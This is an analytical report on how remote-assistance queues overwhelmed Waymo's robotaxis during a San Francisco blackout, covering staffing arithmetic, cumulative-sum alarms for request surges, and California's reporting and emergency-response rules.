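In this fleet, a queue starts to form when the driving time falls below 4.5 minutes, so requests can double from their ordinary level with hardly any effect on the cars. After that, the queue grows fast. Cutting the driving time from four minutes to two makes the queue five times as long. A manager who watches only waiting times will get almost no warning. The share of helpers who are busy is a better guide because it rises from 48% to 100% before the queue forms.

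Requests waiting in the queue can also lead to new ones. A car waiting for help in a junction holds up the cars behind it, and they may request help to get around it.

For comparison, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents served only the 829 cars in San Francisco, a queue would form if the cars drove for less than 5.4 minutes between requests. This estimate is rough because Waymo has not published the time per answer, the 829 cars were probably not all out at once, and the agents also answered cars in other cities.

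### Staffing for questions that come together

On an ordinary day, cars need help with unrelated problems, such as a parked van or a burst pipe. If each car goes ten minutes between requests, about 29 of the 60 helpers are busy on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a staff of 45 would nearly always be enough. A fleet of 6,000 cars would keep 286 helpers busy on average, with a standard deviation of about 17, so 335 would be enough. The larger fleet needs one helper for every 18 cars instead of one for every 13, because more of the random variation cancels out.

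In a blackout, nothing cancels out, because all the cars ask for the same reason.

| Helpers needed | 600 cars | 6,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 10 minutes between requests | 45 | 335 |
| Blackout, 2 minutes between requests | 120 | 1,200 |
| Shortfall with ordinary staffing | 75 | 865 |

A staff large enough to handle independent requests is therefore far too small when all the cars request help at once, and the gap widens as the fleet grows. Better software can widen it too, because if the cars request help half as often on ordinary days, the company can cut its staff by almost half and will then have fewer people during a blackout. In a letter printed in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026), Waymo told the US senator that it plans its staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from expected trips and mileage. It added that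 requests per mile have fallen over time and that staffing will follow. This kind of forecast works for parked vans and burst pipes, but it doesn't account for a blackout.

No company will pay 865 people to wait for a power cut, so it has to reduce the number of cars or requests. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks its helpers' workload in real time and, when necessary, adds helpers, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. In the example with two minutes between requests, the queue disappears once the number of cars driving falls from 600 to 300. Parking 300 cars at 15 a minute takes 20 minutes. Cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark junctions and ask for help, which may be one reason why the trouble in San Francisco continued after Waymo suspended its service.

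Waymo has since suspended service earlier when it had a forecast. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of its cars blocked traffic on flooded streets on 18 November 2026. The company had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later it stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms, and *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports the mayor's thanks. Suspending service before a storm is sensible, but Waymo can't do the same before a substation fire, because there is no forecast for one.

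Answering the most urgent cars first also helps. If 60 helpers take 30 seconds per request, one becomes free every half second, so a car moved to the front of the queue would wait about that long instead of 2.5 minutes. Waymo said at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that it had introduced a way to rank problems by urgency, according to SFCTA. But to use such a ranking, a company has to know which car is blocking an ambulance, and it often learns this by phone from emergency dispatchers. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on its hotline. A company should therefore have staff who only answer that line during an emergency.

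### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's filing describes two fixes. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

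Marking the region gets rid of the queue whatever the size of the fleet. If it removed nine requests in ten, a car that used to request help every two minutes would drive for about 20 minutes between requests, and 60 helpers could easily keep up. But nobody would check the cars' decisions at junctions that may be unusually difficult. The streets are dark, pedestrians can't rely on signals, and in December police officers were directing traffic by hand. The whole fleet also shares the marking, so a mistake in it affects every car in the region.

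How much dropping the checks reduces safety depends on how often a helper stops a car from making a mistake. If checks prevent one dangerous crossing in 1,000, dropping them on 7,000 crossings would allow about seven, but if they prevent one in 100,000, there would probably be none. Markey asked Waymo how often a helper's input changes what a car does, but the company called such figures trade secrets. Helpers also make mistakes, as in Austin, where one wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

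Waymo's change is probably right for simple junctions. The cars had already crossed thousands of them successfully, and a car that blocks a junction for several minutes always does harm. A company could keep the human check for the hardest cases, such as a junction with tram tracks or a police officer in the middle. It could also have people review a random sample of the unchecked crossings the next day. A 5% sample of 7,000 crossings would be 350, and if all were safe, the rule of three would put the rate of unsafe crossings below about 1 in 117.

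### What the logs of single robots miss

Each car that waited in San Francisco might have recorded only a stop at a dark traffic light, a request for help and a late answer. A person or a program had to look at many cars together to see that something was wrong with the fleet. The delivery company with 800 vehicles could watch four things.

| Measure | In one vehicle's log | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
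| Simultaneous stops | A three-minute stop | 60 vehicles stopped at once instead of 10 |
| Clustering | A stop in a side street | Four stopped vehicles in one district |
| Request rate | A question about a dark light | 20 such questions in an hour instead of two |
| Drift between versions | Slightly more questions than last month | Nearly three times as many as a year ago |

*Simultaneous stops.* When each vehicle sends one request for help every four hours and each request takes three minutes to resolve, about ten of the 800 vehicles are stopped at any moment on an ordinary day. The count of stopped vehicles should include those that no longer report, because a vehicle without a network connection sends no requests. A fleet that has lost contact, as the Wuhan robotaxis may have, can therefore appear to have unusually few problems.

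Ten stopped vehicles are normal if they are scattered across the city. If ten vehicles stop at random across 100 equally busy districts, the chance that four or more are in the same district is about 1 in 5,000. Real districts are not equally busy, so the company should compare each one with its own usual number of stops. Clusters also cause more disruption than scattered stops. In San Francisco, a quarter of the 42 reported incidents involved more than one car.

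The company should count requests separately by reason. It normally receives about 200 an hour, and the total varies by about 14 by chance. If questions about dark traffic lights rise from two an hour to 20, the total rises only to 218, which looks like an ordinary busy hour. The problem is obvious in the separate count for dark lights. Waymo's new alert uses requests of this kind.

Request counts become misleading once a queue forms, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. In the example with 600 robotaxis, the helpers receive and answer 120 requests a minute whether 60 or 300 cars are waiting. A control room therefore needs to display how many cars are waiting and how long the oldest request has been in the queue.

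*Drift* is the slowest of these problems. Suppose each weekly version of the policy asks for help 2% more often than the one before. That is close to the normal variation from week to week, so every version passes its comparison with the last. After a year, the vehicles ask for help 2.8 times as often. The company can catch this by also comparing each new version with one from several months ago, using the same recorded or simulated situations for both.

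### An alarm that adds up small rises

The simplest alarm goes off when the requests in a single minute exceed a limit. It catches a sudden jump but can miss a moderate rise that continues for a long time. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up the excess from minute to minute:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is the number of requests in the last minute, and k is a reference level slightly above the average. The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen threshold, h. In ordinary times x is usually below k, so S keeps falling back to zero.

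Suppose the 600 robotaxis normally send about 60 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 8, and the company sets k at 64 and h at 60. Then some traffic lights go out.

| Minute | Requests | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0 |
| 2 | 63 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 11 |
| 4 | 78 | 25 |
| 5 | 74 | 35 |
| 6 | 80 | 51 |
| 7 | 79 | 66, alarm |

The alarm goes off in the fifth minute of the outage. A limit of 90 requests in one minute would have missed the outage. The helpers can answer 120 requests a minute, so they are still keeping up, and the company has time to act before a queue forms.

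A lower alarm level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. If requests vary independently from minute to minute, the averages are roughly as follows.

| Alarm level h | Delay if requests rise to 76 a minute | Delay if they rise to 68 | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 hours |
| 60 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 days |
| 90 | 8 minutes | 23 minutes | over a year |

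Raising h from 30 to 90 delays the warning of the larger rise by only five minutes, while false alarms fall from about five a day to less than one a year. The delay grows in proportion to h, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so the company can set h fairly high unless it needs to detect very small rises.

Real requests would set off more false alarms than the table suggests. Traffic has rush hours, so k has to follow the usual level for each hour and day of the week. A football match can also raise requests for a whole evening without any danger. The company could use two alarm levels. At 60, the system would call in a manager, who can tolerate a false alarm every week or two. At 90, it would automatically stop accepting new trips.

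An automatic response matters most in a sudden blackout. If all 600 cars suddenly start requesting help every two minutes instead of every ten, about 250 requests arrive in the first minute, and the alarm goes off at any of these levels. But about 270 cars are waiting within five minutes, before managers have had time to meet and decide what to do. There was more warning before the San Francisco surge, because some lights had already been dark for five hours. Waymo then took 55 minutes to suspend its service. An alarm of this kind would probably have gone off within a few minutes of 5 p.m., though nobody outside the company has the request counts to check.

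### Who can see the data

California already collects much of the data an outsider would need. A year before the blackout, the California Public Utilities Commission issued its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It defines a stoppage event as a stop that lasts longer than a set time and that the car can't end without outside help. The duration runs from when the car stops, even if it stopped for a routine reason, until it moves again.

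For every stop of two minutes or more, a company must report when and where it happened, whether passengers were on board and how it ended. It must also report what the car blocked, such as a junction, a bus route or the way out of a fire station. For stops of 30 seconds or more, the company reports monthly figures for the whole fleet, including the average and median length and the share that needed manual removal.

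These figures don't include the number of cars stopped at the same time. A monthly median could also hide one evening of long stops among thousands of short ones. The commission's staff could use the start and end times of the longer stops to work out how many cars were stopped at any moment, but only afterwards, because companies report once a quarter. Robotaxi companies argued that monthly reports would be too much work, and the commission agreed to quarterly ones. Reports covering 20 December were due on 1 February, six weeks after the blackout, although staff can request data sooner.

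San Francisco can't do this calculation because Waymo claims that detailed stoppage data are confidential. The commission's 2024 decision put off ruling on such claims. On 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets when officials asked how many cars had stalled and when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the figures of 829 cars and 1,593 stops, but said it was not giving up its confidentiality claims in general. In February the city's transport agency still had no data on how long the stops lasted or where they happened. It asked the commission to reject confidentiality for any stop on a public road.

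The city has the better argument about where cars stop and for how long. Anyone on the street can see a stopped car and time the stop, so a competitor would learn little from a list of stops. Waymo has a stronger case for keeping the rate of help requests confidential, because that rate shows how much help the software still needs. Even so, a regulator could receive the rate without publishing it.

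At the hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity. Withholding the ratio was odd, because two weeks earlier the company had published the numbers needed to calculate it, 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's letter to Markey included both numbers but also described operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer figure.

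The ratio isn't enough to judge whether a fleet has adequate help. It is a worldwide average, and Waymo lets agents answer only the kinds of request they have passed a test for, so fewer than 70 agents may have been able to answer questions about traffic lights. The queue formula also needs the time per answer and the driving time between requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none of seven companies would disclose how often their helpers step in. The commission's ride counts, however, are public, and Hubbard (2026) used them in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to show that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

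Regulators could avoid part of the argument over trade secrets by asking companies for results. The most useful would be the longest time that any car waited for an answer and the largest number of cars waiting at once. A company could meet a limit on these with more helpers, fewer cars or better software, and would not have to reveal which. Waymo has opposed a related idea, a standard for how quickly its staff answer passengers, arguing that staffing and response times may vary as the service grows. That is a reason to choose the limit carefully, but the limit is also meant to keep a service from growing faster than its staff.

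California has since made rules about emergency calls, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars to leave an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of such an order (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

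These rules address some of the worst problems in December, when one dispatcher's call took 53 minutes. In another case, 21 minutes after the city had told companies to avoid the area around a fire, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car blocking the street. But the 30-second limit applies only to phone calls, so a company could meet it while 300 of its cars waited for remote assistance. An order to leave may not help a car that is waiting for permission to cross a junction, unless the order also lets it cross without that permission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules leave the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements unchanged, so they did not make stoppage reports more frequent.

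No federal rules govern remote assistance yet. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he has asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate and is working on a bill. San Francisco's transport agency wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could simulate a blackout in which every car requests help at once, with only the company's usual staff on duty.
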